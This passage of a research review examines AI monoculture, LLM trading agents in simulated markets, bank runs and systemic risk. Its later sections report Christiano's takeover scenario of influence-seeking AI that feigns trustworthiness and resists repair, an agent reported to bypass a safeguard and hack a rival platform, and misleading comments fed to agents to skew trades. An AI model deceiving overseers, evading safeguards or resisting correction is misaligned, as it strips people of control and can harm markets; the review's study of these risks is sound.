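Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. In their tests, pairs of answers with clearly different ideas still had a median similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range for different models. This overlap explains much of the effect but not all of it, because answers to the same request in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

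Even the critics found strong agreement when they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, with 80.5% of the 750 answers comparing it to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the instructions could make answers more varied. Neither study collected answers from people, so neither can show that the models are less varied than human writers.

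### Similar by default or because it pays

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with 301 people by asking them to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Some only had to give a valid answer, which measured similarity by default. Others were told they would earn a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, or for giving a different one. The people could win a dollar, while the models were only told of a reward. The table gives the chance that two partners' answers matched.

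| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. The reward did change their answers. When asked for a positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8% of the time by default, but 78.8% of the time when rewarded for matching. Pairs of models that agreed more by default also tended to agree more when trying to match and when trying to differ.

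Partners who cannot communicate can avoid matching only if they differ or choose at random. Two partners who each pick a letter at random will differ 96% of the time. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but two copies that reason alike can settle on the same obscure answer. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11%. The results date from November 2025 and may overstate the weakness of current models, because models that work through a problem in steps did better than the others.

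Setting the models to produce the most random text they could did not bring them up to the human level of variety. Having each model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random helped more, reducing matches to 12% between copies and 4% between different models. A model's "random" choice still favours some answers, which an ordinary random number generator would not. German engineers proposed the same remedy for older solar inverters, whose switch-off thresholds would be assigned at random.

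### The case for a single algorithm

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 hiring paper, has since questioned how much of the worry is justified. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the analogy to a single-crop farm, which can lose everything to one disease, proves little about algorithms. Contrary to what critics say, a shared hiring algorithm might not shut the same people out of every job, because a candidate who narrowly misses one may be first in line for the next. And if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

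Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and found that similar models can both harm and help applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If each firm had picked a quarter of applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. But when each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one, sharing a model gave successful applicants jobs they liked better. Firms hired best when they used the newest models from different makers, even though these made more similar errors than models chosen at random.

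Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm can combine many others into an ensemble. If nine estimates of a candidate's ability have independent errors, typically of 0.5, the error of their average is typically about 0.17. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared such an average hired slightly better candidates than firms with separate algorithms, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worse than both.

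This advantage depends on the algorithms making independent errors. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the algorithms share, as the variance formula at the start of this report shows. In the Colombian test, a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that real algorithms make correlated errors, but correlation weakens the case for separate algorithms too. They also doubt that building an ensemble is always practical, because someone would have to gather the information that each firm now collects for itself.

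They find the objection about learning most compelling. If a good option does badly at first, everyone who relies on the same record may stop trying it. Groups with separate records each get a chance to discover that it is good. In simulations of 1,000 successive choices between two options, separate groups were more likely to identify the better one. In practice, a shared algorithm can avoid much of this problem by sometimes trying options that look worse.

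These arguments are strong for hiring, where each firm that hires somebody forces the next firm to choose somebody else. But in a falling market, each sale can prompt others to sell. An ensemble would also be a single component that all its users depend on, so bad data could mislead them all at once.

### From answers to actions under stress

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns of "monoculture collapse", in which AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. But an agent's actions also depend on its instructions, its data and what it owns, so similar answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar actions. In 1987, portfolio insurers used nearly the same formula but carried out different shares of the sales it required. In 2010, trading firms with different rules withdrew from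 the market together. Ross and colleagues measured how AI models trade rather than relying on their answers.

Models trained on the same data can lack the same information, which is a more specific reason to expect them to fail together under stress. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from chance during training from those that come from gaps in the data. Retraining the model can help with the first kind, but only more data can reliably fix the second. If one case in 1,000 is of an unusual type, a set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none, and every model trained on that set may then make the same mistake. With 5,000 examples, the chance of having none is below 1%. The paper's proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, but crashes and blackouts are also rare, so AI agents could plausibly share a weakness in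 handling them that tests on ordinary questions would miss.

Agents that have difficulty choosing differently from one another could also overload backup systems in an emergency. Suppose a data centre fails and 1,000 copies of an agent must each move their work to one of ten others. If they choose at random, each site receives about 100. If any two copies make the same choice 27% of the time, as in the experiment, the most popular site receives between 270 and 520. A site with room for 200 would be overloaded, much as work from the failed data centre near London used up its neighbours' spare capacity in October 2026. A program that assigned the sites at random would prevent this, even if all 1,000 agents used the same model.

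## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets

Researchers have put AI agents into simulated markets to see how they trade, because similar answers to test questions do not show this. In a simulation, researchers can run the same crash with and without the agents. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did. In another, 400 agents nearly doubled the depth of a crash. The experiments differed in what the agents knew, how they made decisions, their instructions and how easily their trades moved the price.

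### How many agents trade today

Trading programs that use machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets, according to *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin. That figure covers far more than agents that read the news and choose their own trades. Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites more than 150,000 accounts for agents built on language models, a figure the American brokerage Robinhood had reported by September 2026. The number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control or how often they trade.

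Safeguards are patchy. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked a way to shut down an AI model quickly or a procedure for reporting its failures. They also examined the code of seven published trading agents and found that none enforced a loss limit outside the language model. These agents are research prototypes not connected to a broker, so anyone who used one for real trading could add a limit. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found 80 studies that had tested such systems by letting them trade, mostly on past data or in simulations. Only 47 reported explicit trading costs.

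### Following the crowd

In 2009 the economists Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader had a private signal about the value, white for 100 or blue for 0, which was right 70% of the time. Traders could also see earlier trades. A trader was herding if they ignored their signal and did what most others had done.

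In a Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In one version, the price fully reflected the earlier trades, so following one's own signal was always best. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

In the other version, the dealer who set the price thought there was only a 15% chance that anyone had real information, so the price moved too little. After two purchases, it had risen only from 50 to 58. A trader who knew that the signals were real should then have valued the asset at about 69, even with a blue signal, and bought it, so herding was sometimes profitable.

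The table shows the decisions in this version. Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated the breakdown of the professionals' herding in a revised version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

| Decision | Professionals | Models | Models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one colour, did not trade on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
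| Traded with the crowd | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Traded against the crowd | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Did not trade on either colour | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 4% | 0% | 5% |

The models resisted herding largely because of a reasoning error. Most of them valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, regardless of earlier trades. They therefore missed every chance to profit from herding, and such chances arose in 37% of their decisions. A better model might avoid this error and herd more.

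To see what might happen if a firm tuned its agents for profit, Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable. The models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Telling them only to act as professional traders who maximise profits made little difference.

Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets in which traders behaved like each of these groups. With the profit-seeking models, the price usually reached the true value fastest. By the hundredth trade, it was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of the runs. But in a few runs, misleading early signals started a herd that drove the price the wrong way, and in the worst case it was off by almost the full 100. An average over ordinary days could hide this risk, because profit-seeking usually works better than the alternatives.

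The colour of the signals could also affect a model's trades. When red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, even though its instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, so newer models may not have this weakness. All four models are now old, and each market in the main experiment lasted only eight trades.

### Runs on funds and banks

In a run, investors withdraw because they expect others to withdraw. The ECB bulletin, by Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti, describes a simulated fund whose investors can redeem their shares for a small but certain payment or stay for a payment that could be larger but is nothing if the fund fails.

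One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each action is worth and updates it after every result:

$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(\text{payoff}-Q_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far each result moves the estimate. Suppose redeeming always pays 100, while staying pays 120 nineteen times in twenty and nothing otherwise, for an average of 114. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the program has learned that average, one failure lowers its estimate to 91, and it switches to redeeming. Two good payments would bring the estimate back above 100, but the program can't receive them while it redeems, so it stays with redeeming unless it occasionally tries staying.

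Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. In the simulation, all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the fund was sound and they would all have earned more by staying.

Language models never redeemed their shares when the fund was strong. When it was in middling condition, it could survive if everyone stayed but not if everyone redeemed, so it made sense to do whatever the others did. In that case, copies of the same model with the same instructions formed different expectations about each other, and some redeemed while others stayed.

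Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made the models' expectations more similar and led them to take the same action. This made the outcome more predictable but not necessarily safer, because the models could all leave the fund. The Q-learning investors did not respond to the extra information.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) found language models much more prone to runs. In each simulation, 15 copies of one model held deposits in a bank for up to 12 rounds. The bank had to sell assets at a discount when withdrawals used up its cash. It would have survived if the depositors had left their money in, but it failed in 77% of the simulations. With four of the seven models tested, it failed every time. In a similar test with lenders who could refuse to renew a loan, 83% of the simulations ended in default.

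The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail, like the middle range in the ECB experiment. They also asked each depositor for a probability of withdrawing, then used it to draw the action at random. If every depositor reported only a 10% chance in each round, about 72% would withdraw within 12 rounds. Low probabilities could therefore empty the bank without any model choosing to run, and each withdrawal gave the other depositors reason to report higher ones.

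Letting depositors form a coalition, whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, reduced the failure rate from 77% to 26%. The coalition worked best when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank. Each model was run only five times under each set of rules, so the differences between models are less reliable than the overall result.

### The same commentary for every trader

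Ross and colleagues measured how similarly models trade by giving seven of them 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They then removed the part of each model's orders that the gap explained and compared the rest.

These remainders were more similar for pairs of more capable models. A score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, together with whether the two models came from the same company, explained 58% of the differences in similarity between pairs. Sharing a company had no significant effect on its own. Shared behaviour accounted for about half of the variation in an average model's remainder. By the formula for the effective number of systems, even an unlimited number of such models would therefore be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

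However, the remainders include sensible reactions to trends and analysts' views, so similar remainders are not necessarily shared mistakes. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence of a link with capability than 21 separate observations would be. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models were already available when the paper came out.

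A second experiment put the models in a market with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each agent received a reasonably accurate estimate of that value. The price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced more of the random traders. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did better because it traded more aggressively whenever it saw a gap between the price and its estimate.

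Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every agent's information in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower value. In all-agent markets, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error with only random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet's orders now moved the price towards the true value, whereas every order had done so with ordinary mixed commentary.

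This result depends less on the models' similarity than it may seem, because any trader who believed the comments would aim for a price 20–23% too low, however it reasoned. Each market also contained only one type of model, so the experiment did not test whether more capable models from different companies would do more damage together. The experiment with ordinary or misleading commentary had three runs per condition, and the earlier one without commentary had five. The increase was large, but so few runs cannot show how often rare outcomes would occur.

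### Selling into a crash

Wang and Saxena studied agents that already own shares. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash what they would do with 300 shares after various price changes, with and without a headline about an investigation into the company. They then built simulated agents that bought and sold with the same probabilities as the models.

The three models reacted similarly to the headline but not to prices. After the headline, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

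The simulated market ran for an hour and traded one stock with a true value of $100 a share. Other investors bought below that price and sold above it. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, which is about how long one published trading agent needs. The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents.

| Situation | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sale, no agents | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
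| Large sale, with agents | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Large sale, agents with halts and loss limits | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| False headline, no agents | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| False headline, with agents | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| False headline, agents with halts and loss limits | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The large sale imitates the crash of 2010. DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the fall because they sold as their losses grew, and their selling caused further losses. In the simple multiplier, $g$ was about 0.47 for DeepSeek, 0.15 for Gemini and zero for Luna. The same market can therefore be stable or fragile depending on which model its agents use.

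The false headline, by contrast, was a shared input that made all three models sell whether or not prices were falling. With 400 agents, the price fell at least 5% in every run. The agents owned 120,000 shares in total. When another seller sold that many over ten minutes in a market without agents, the price fell only 2.6%. The price fell further with the agents because they sold all their shares within about four minutes, faster than other investors could buy.

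Spreading out the decisions helped. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still caused one in 97% of runs with 600. Speeding up the agents worsened the other type of crash, which began with a large sale. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the sale led to a 35.9% fall.

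Limit Up-Limit Down, the exchange rule that pauses trading in individual shares, did not trigger in any of 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents. Its limits are based on a five-minute average price, which fell along with the current price. The rule helped more in the faster crash that began with the large sale, where it triggered about twice per run and reduced the fall with DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

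Two controls outside the model prevented the agents from causing or deepening a crash. One stopped an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the model to respond. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. The halts sometimes started when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, they stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times.

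The loss limit worked because agents that reached it stopped trading instead of selling. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a rule that made agents sell after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed more agents past the 3% threshold, as forced liquidations can do in cryptocurrency markets.

These figures depend heavily on the simulated market. Its investors who buy underpriced shares always know the true value and never leave, whereas many buyers withdrew in 2010, so a real fall could be deeper. Real markets also have fast traders who might buy before the price fell that far. The models' probabilities came from only nine answers for each situation. Given this uncertainty, the 17.3% fall could be anywhere from 15.8% to 18.1%, but the results for smaller sales are much less certain. In a separate check, Luna directly made each agent's decisions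 after the false headline, and crashes were as frequent as in the main simulation.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is whether the agents had separate information. In Hansen and Lee's second version, three of the four models followed their own signal every time. Suppose 100 such agents each have a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. About 70 will trade in the right direction, and the majority will almost always be right. If they all have the same signal, all 100 will be wrong together 30% of the time. No agent copies another in either case. Hansen and Lee define herding as copying others despite one's own information, so their low figure doesn't rule out that agents sharing a news feed would all make the same mistake.

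Agents also need some idea of what an asset is worth to resist a falling price. Ross and colleagues gave their agents an estimate of the true value, and Hansen and Lee gave theirs enough information to calculate one. Wang and Saxena's agents had the share's name, its recent prices and their own profit or loss, but no estimate of its value. An agent that values an asset at 30 will buy it at 15, which slows the fall, while one whose only information is that it has lost 3% may sell and make the fall worse.

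The type of AI also matters. The Q-learning investors left a sound fund because of bad experiences, while the language models had no such experiences and stayed because they reasoned from a description of the fund. A language model with a long memory of its own losses might behave more like the Q-learning investors, but the ECB experiment did not test this.

Varying the agents' instructions helped when it led some to hold their shares, but did harm when it gave others a reason to sell. When 200 DeepSeek agents all had the same instructions, 92% of runs crashed after the false headline. Assigning them five investment styles, such as day trader and long-term saver, reduced that to 4%. But some of these styles involved selling when prices fell. Luna agents had not deepened the 9.2% crash at all under the original instructions, but with the five styles, 400 of them deepened it to 12.7%.

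Finally, agents do more damage in a market with few other buyers. When Wang and Saxena doubled trading by investors who knew the true value, the large sale with 400 DeepSeek agents made the price fall 8.6% instead of 17.3%. In a market five times as deep as the original, it took 1,500 agents for the false headline to cause a crash in every run. That is only 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported, but those accounts would all have to own the same share, use models that react the same way and see the headline at about the same time.

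## How far the older episodes are a guide to AI agents

Officials at the Bank of England worry that AI trading agents will repeat a familiar problem by reacting to a shock in similar ways and amplifying it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a worse outcome, unlike any earlier episode, in which automated systems fail one after another during a crisis and people cannot regain control afterwards because some of those systems try to keep it. The older episodes are much better evidence for the officials' worry than for Christiano's scenario.

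### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) traces the trouble to how developers train AI models. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own ends would also score well, because it would do good work to gain more responsibility. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. They are more likely because many different goals give a system reason to seek influence. But training changes systems gradually, so developers might get a well-behaved one before any was capable enough to gain by pretending to be well-behaved.

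Choosing AI systems that seem trustworthy would not keep out systems that seek influence, because their best strategy would then be to seem trustworthy. Once AI systems could outthink people, other AI systems would have to check them, and the checkers might seek influence too.

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking AI systems would cooperate as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automation. Once people couldn't, the systems might gain more from a collapse. A shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could make a few automated systems fail. Conditions would then be less like those in which other systems had trained, so more would fail, and frightened people would add to the damage. Society could lower the risk by relying less on such systems, but Christiano thought this might be very expensive. If engineers were good at fixing small failures, there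 might also be no medium-sized failure to persuade people to accept the expense.

An online commenter objected that the most influential systems would police each other because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Another replied that these systems might expect people to take their influence away, or might hope to seize resources in the confusion. The second commenter gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves without much coordination. Neither commenter had evidence about AI systems, and Christiano thought people would probably avoid such a catastrophe.

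### The Bank of England's concern

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned of a more ordinary danger in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said agents could amplify market volatility if they responded alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. She also asked, as a research question rather than a proposal, whether markets need something like trading pauses or "kill switches", which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September.

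The Bank's concern goes back to at least May 2024, when Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech about trading agents that could amplify shocks or collude without anyone noticing (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*).

The danger still lies mostly in the future. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading. One reason was that firms considered the models too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. It also noted that a firm deciding whether to use agents may ignore the harm that sharper market movements would do to everyone else.

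In November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

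The Bank of England is running simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to learn which features of an agent's design make it follow the crowd. Some members of the AI Consortium, a group of specialists that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority convene, asked whether such risks differ from those of ordinary trading programs. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February list two differences that members saw: AI models can respond differently to the same input, and they can operate on a larger scale.

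### Triggers that nobody wrote down

German engineers could plan the 50.2 Hz retrofit because a rule stated the threshold. An AI model contains billions of numbers, but none of them is the price at which it will sell. Its owner can find that price only by testing the model in different situations, and random tests can miss rare conditions just as training data can. If one situation in a million triggers a sell-off by the model, the owner needs about 3 million random tests for a 95% chance of including one.

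*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent's response may be impossible to reproduce, so one failure reveals little about whether that agent or a similar one will fail again. After the 2016 Californian fire, by contrast, a single investigation identified a setting that many solar inverters shared.

The older systems were not always so easy to understand, however. Trading firms did not disclose their rules for pausing trading in 2010, and the inverters in Texas had a shutdown function that was not listed among their ride-through settings. AI models have one advantage, which is that researchers can run the same model through a thousand simulated crashes. Nobody could do that with the fund managers of August 2007. These tests are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in a real crisis, and Breeden cites evidence that some models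 do not.

In Germany, installers had to visit hundreds of thousands of sites to correct inverters, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all its customers at once. A faulty replacement would reach them just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's file did. Members of the AI Consortium complained that suppliers often change their products at short notice and that the firms using them have little control over the changes.

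### Varied actions can hide a shared reaction

A relay does the same thing whenever it measures the same current and voltage. An AI agent's action also depends on its instructions, its tools, what it has just read and, in part, chance. These differences can lead agents to react differently from one another, but they can also make a shared reaction hard to detect in advance.

If 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of selling on an ordinary day, each for its own reasons, about 50 will sell, give or take 7, and their decisions will show almost no correlation. If a headline then raises every agent's chance to 80%, about 800 will sell. Each decision is still partly random, but in a group this large the randomness cancels out and the headline's effect does not. In the market simulations, a false headline had this kind of effect on models from three different makers.

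Shared errors can also build up slowly. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June contrast a supplier's outage, which can spread visibly within minutes, with errors that become apparent only when someone compares many firms. The older episodes are a poor guide to how common such hidden errors are, because investigators study collapses. They rarely reported on similar systems that all made the same small mistake for years, or that met a shock without trouble.

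Portfolio insurers in 1987 and quantitative funds in 2007 sold together without agreeing to, because they had adopted similar methods. These cases contradict Reed and colleagues' claim that people act alike only on purpose, which is their reason for treating correlation between agents as a new kind of risk. On this point, the older episodes are a closer match for AI agents than Reed and colleagues suggest.

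A widely shared error may not cause a collapse. In the theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026), traders who make the same mistakes cause excess volatility, but losses multiply only if the AI's predictions also influence what they predict. The multiplier has the same form as $1/(1-g)$. Meng and Chen estimate that the quantity in place of $g$ is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would enlarge extreme losses by 18% to 54%. The estimate is shaky because they infer the spread of AI from how similar institutions' shareholdings have become, and shareholdings would also become more similar if human managers crowded into the same shares.

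### Agents that anticipate each other

Unlike the relays that tripped in the 2003 blackout, traders can anticipate each other. In 1987, some firms sold early because they expected portfolio insurers to sell. AI agents can also anticipate each other, and an agent that knows its rivals run the same model can predict their actions by working out what it would do in their place.

AI agents that anticipate one another could make a fixed trigger unstable. If every agent plans to sell after a 10% fall, an agent that expects this has reason to sell at 9%, before the others. An agent that expects its rivals to do that will sell at 8%, and so on. In the extreme case, they all sell at the first sign of trouble, and a threshold researchers measured in earlier tests no longer applies.

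Foresight can also steady a market, because buyers who recognise automatic selling need not mistake it for bad news, as in Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash. Power grids are no guide to which effect will be stronger, so the market episodes are the better comparison. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, warns that regulators may find it hard to detect interactions between agents, because the agents' strategies can change quickly and outsiders cannot see them.

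### Slower than relays, faster than committees

Reaction times for AI agents fall between those of the automatic and human systems in the earlier episodes. The table uses the earlier example, in which $g$ is 0.9 and a 1% fall grows to 9% after 21 rounds of reaction.

| Who or what reacts | One round | 21 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Backup relay on a power line | 1–2 seconds | 21–42 seconds |
| AI trading agent of the kind in the simulations | About 4 minutes | About 84 minutes |
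| Managers who meet once a day | 1 day | About a month |

People could in principle step in within 84 minutes. But FirstEnergy's operators had about 110 minutes between when their alarms failed and when the Sammis–Star line was lost, and they cut off no customers in that time. Several firms would also have to recognise that they were part of the same fall. Breeden considers it unrealistic for a person to approve every action an agent takes.

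The four minutes are not fixed for AI agents either. An agent can take minutes to choose a strategy and then start an ordinary program that trades in milliseconds. Faster models would also shorten the time needed to choose the strategy.

### Systems that would resist repair

The older episodes differ most from the AI case in that no relay or sell program wanted a collapse, concealed its settings or resisted the engineer who came to change them. Navinder Sarao deceived other traders' programs before the flash crash of 2010, but he was after profit, and the police could arrest him. Christiano likewise distinguishes his scenario from an ordinary accident, after which people can rebuild, because after the collapse he describes they would still face capable systems that they could probably not remove.

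The frequency of past accidents is also a poor guide to what an opponent could do. If two independent safeguards are each out of action 1% of the time, both are out for about 53 minutes a year. A random shock is unlikely to arrive in those minutes, but a hostile system could time one to hit then. Nagaraj and Lee similarly distinguish a bad update, which they treat as another accidental shock, from an attacker, who chooses when and where to strike. A model that many firms share is an attractive target, because one successful attack can reach all of them.

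Correlated failure does not require intent. The Financial Policy Committee's November assessment warned that agents could cause harm even if each one worked as intended, as relays did in the 2003 blackout. The cascade in Christiano's scenario likewise requires only that many machines fail under unfamiliar conditions. The older episodes make that part of his scenario plausible, but they provide no evidence about whether influence-seeking systems exist. Researchers can investigate that only by studying AI models themselves.

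Some agents could fall between these two cases. An agent may work around a safeguard simply because the safeguard blocks its task. Reed and colleagues warn that training by trial and error can encourage this, and cite a July 2026 newspaper report about an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform. Such an agent could make recovery harder even without seeking power. Engineers can end a retry storm by rejecting the repeated requests, but an agent whose request is rejected might look for another way to complete its task.

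### Who would carry out the repair

Recovery from the older failures usually depended on people or equipment outside the failed system. Exchange staff cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010. Power from France and Morocco helped restart the Spanish grid, and technicians removed CrowdStrike's file by hand. Recovery was harder when the repair tools were inside the failed system. In December 2024, OpenAI's engineers knew which program to remove from their servers, but they could reach it only through the control systems it had overloaded.

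AI agents in charge of recovery could have the same fault as the agents they are meant to repair. If a bank's trading agents and recovery agent all use a model that misreads a certain kind of price data, the recovery agent may conclude that the trading agents are behaving correctly. A recovery agent that used a different model might detect the error, but it would still need a working network, valid passwords and trustworthy records, and the failure might have taken away any of these.

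People may also lose the knowledge they need to take over from AI. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, suggests that companies may automate even the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it. Meng and Chen assume in their model that human judgement gets worse with disuse, so a market that has come to depend on AI does not return to its earlier state when the pressure to adopt AI eases. This result comes from their assumptions, not from observing real markets, but such a loss of judgement would stay hidden until people had to work without the AI.

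Breeden raised three possibilities for banks: a completely separate backup, the ability to rebuild core systems from empty machines, and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022. A backup that shares the main system's design can fail in the same way. Near London in October 2026, a data centre's main and standby generator controllers ran identical logic and made the same error.

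A bank that takes over for another needs spare capacity. If one of five equal banks fails, the other four must each handle 25% more work. If two fail, the remaining three must each handle 67% more. Banks that share an AI model are more likely to fail together. Rebuilding from empty machines relies least on whatever has failed, but it is likely to be the slowest of the three options.

### How the proposed safeguards compare with the record

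Limits outside the model have the strongest support. Reed and colleagues argue that firms should use technical means to restrict what an agent can do, because reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. The AI Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", controls that separate a model's reasoning from the actions that ordinary software carries out. These controls work even if nobody can predict what the model will do. Price bands in stock markets, for example, block a sale at one cent regardless of why a program placed the order.

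The older episodes also show that a limit should block harmful actions, not force new ones. Forced liquidations, early relay trips and Amazon's health checks all protected something at first but made the wider problem worse. Stopping an agent can also do harm. Members of the AI Consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also holds up payments across the financial system. Stopping an agent after it has bought shares, but before it has made the trade that offsets the risk, would leave its owner exposed. Firms therefore have to decide in advance what an agent may finish before it stops.

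A kill switch also has to cover the whole market. Adrian warns that kill switches and trading pauses may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where trading does not pass through one exchange. Cryptocurrency trading had this weakness in October 2025, because most exchanges had no pauses and none could stop trading on the others.

Staged release protects well against faults that appear quickly, such as the one in CrowdStrike's file, but less well against faults that appear only in unusual conditions. Google's faulty code of 2025 passed through a staged rollout because no existing rule used it. A model that sells heavily only after a 10% fall would also pass through a rollout during a calm month. To catch it, developers would need to add simulated market crashes to the rollout.

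Staging also takes time, which conflicts with Breeden's advice to install security fixes quickly, before attackers can study a fix and find the flaw it repairs. A bank can delay a risky update only if its supplier keeps the old version available.

Using several suppliers helps most when one of them has an outage or sends out a bad update. It helps less when all the models react alike to the same news, since models from different makers share many errors. Firms may have little choice anyway. A survey that AI Consortium members conducted among their professional contacts suggested there are few alternative suppliers of models and computing power. Britain can place critical suppliers to finance under direct oversight but had designated none by April 2026, according to Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

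Nagaraj and Lee want to limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. They prove that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible and no review can catch the action in time. But many of the older failures were partly reversible. Exchanges cancelled trades and Binance compensated customers, so monitoring may be worth more in practice than their result suggests. Their argument about incentives is easier to apply. Each firm bears the full cost of prevention but receives only part of the benefit, so firms left to themselves will do too little.

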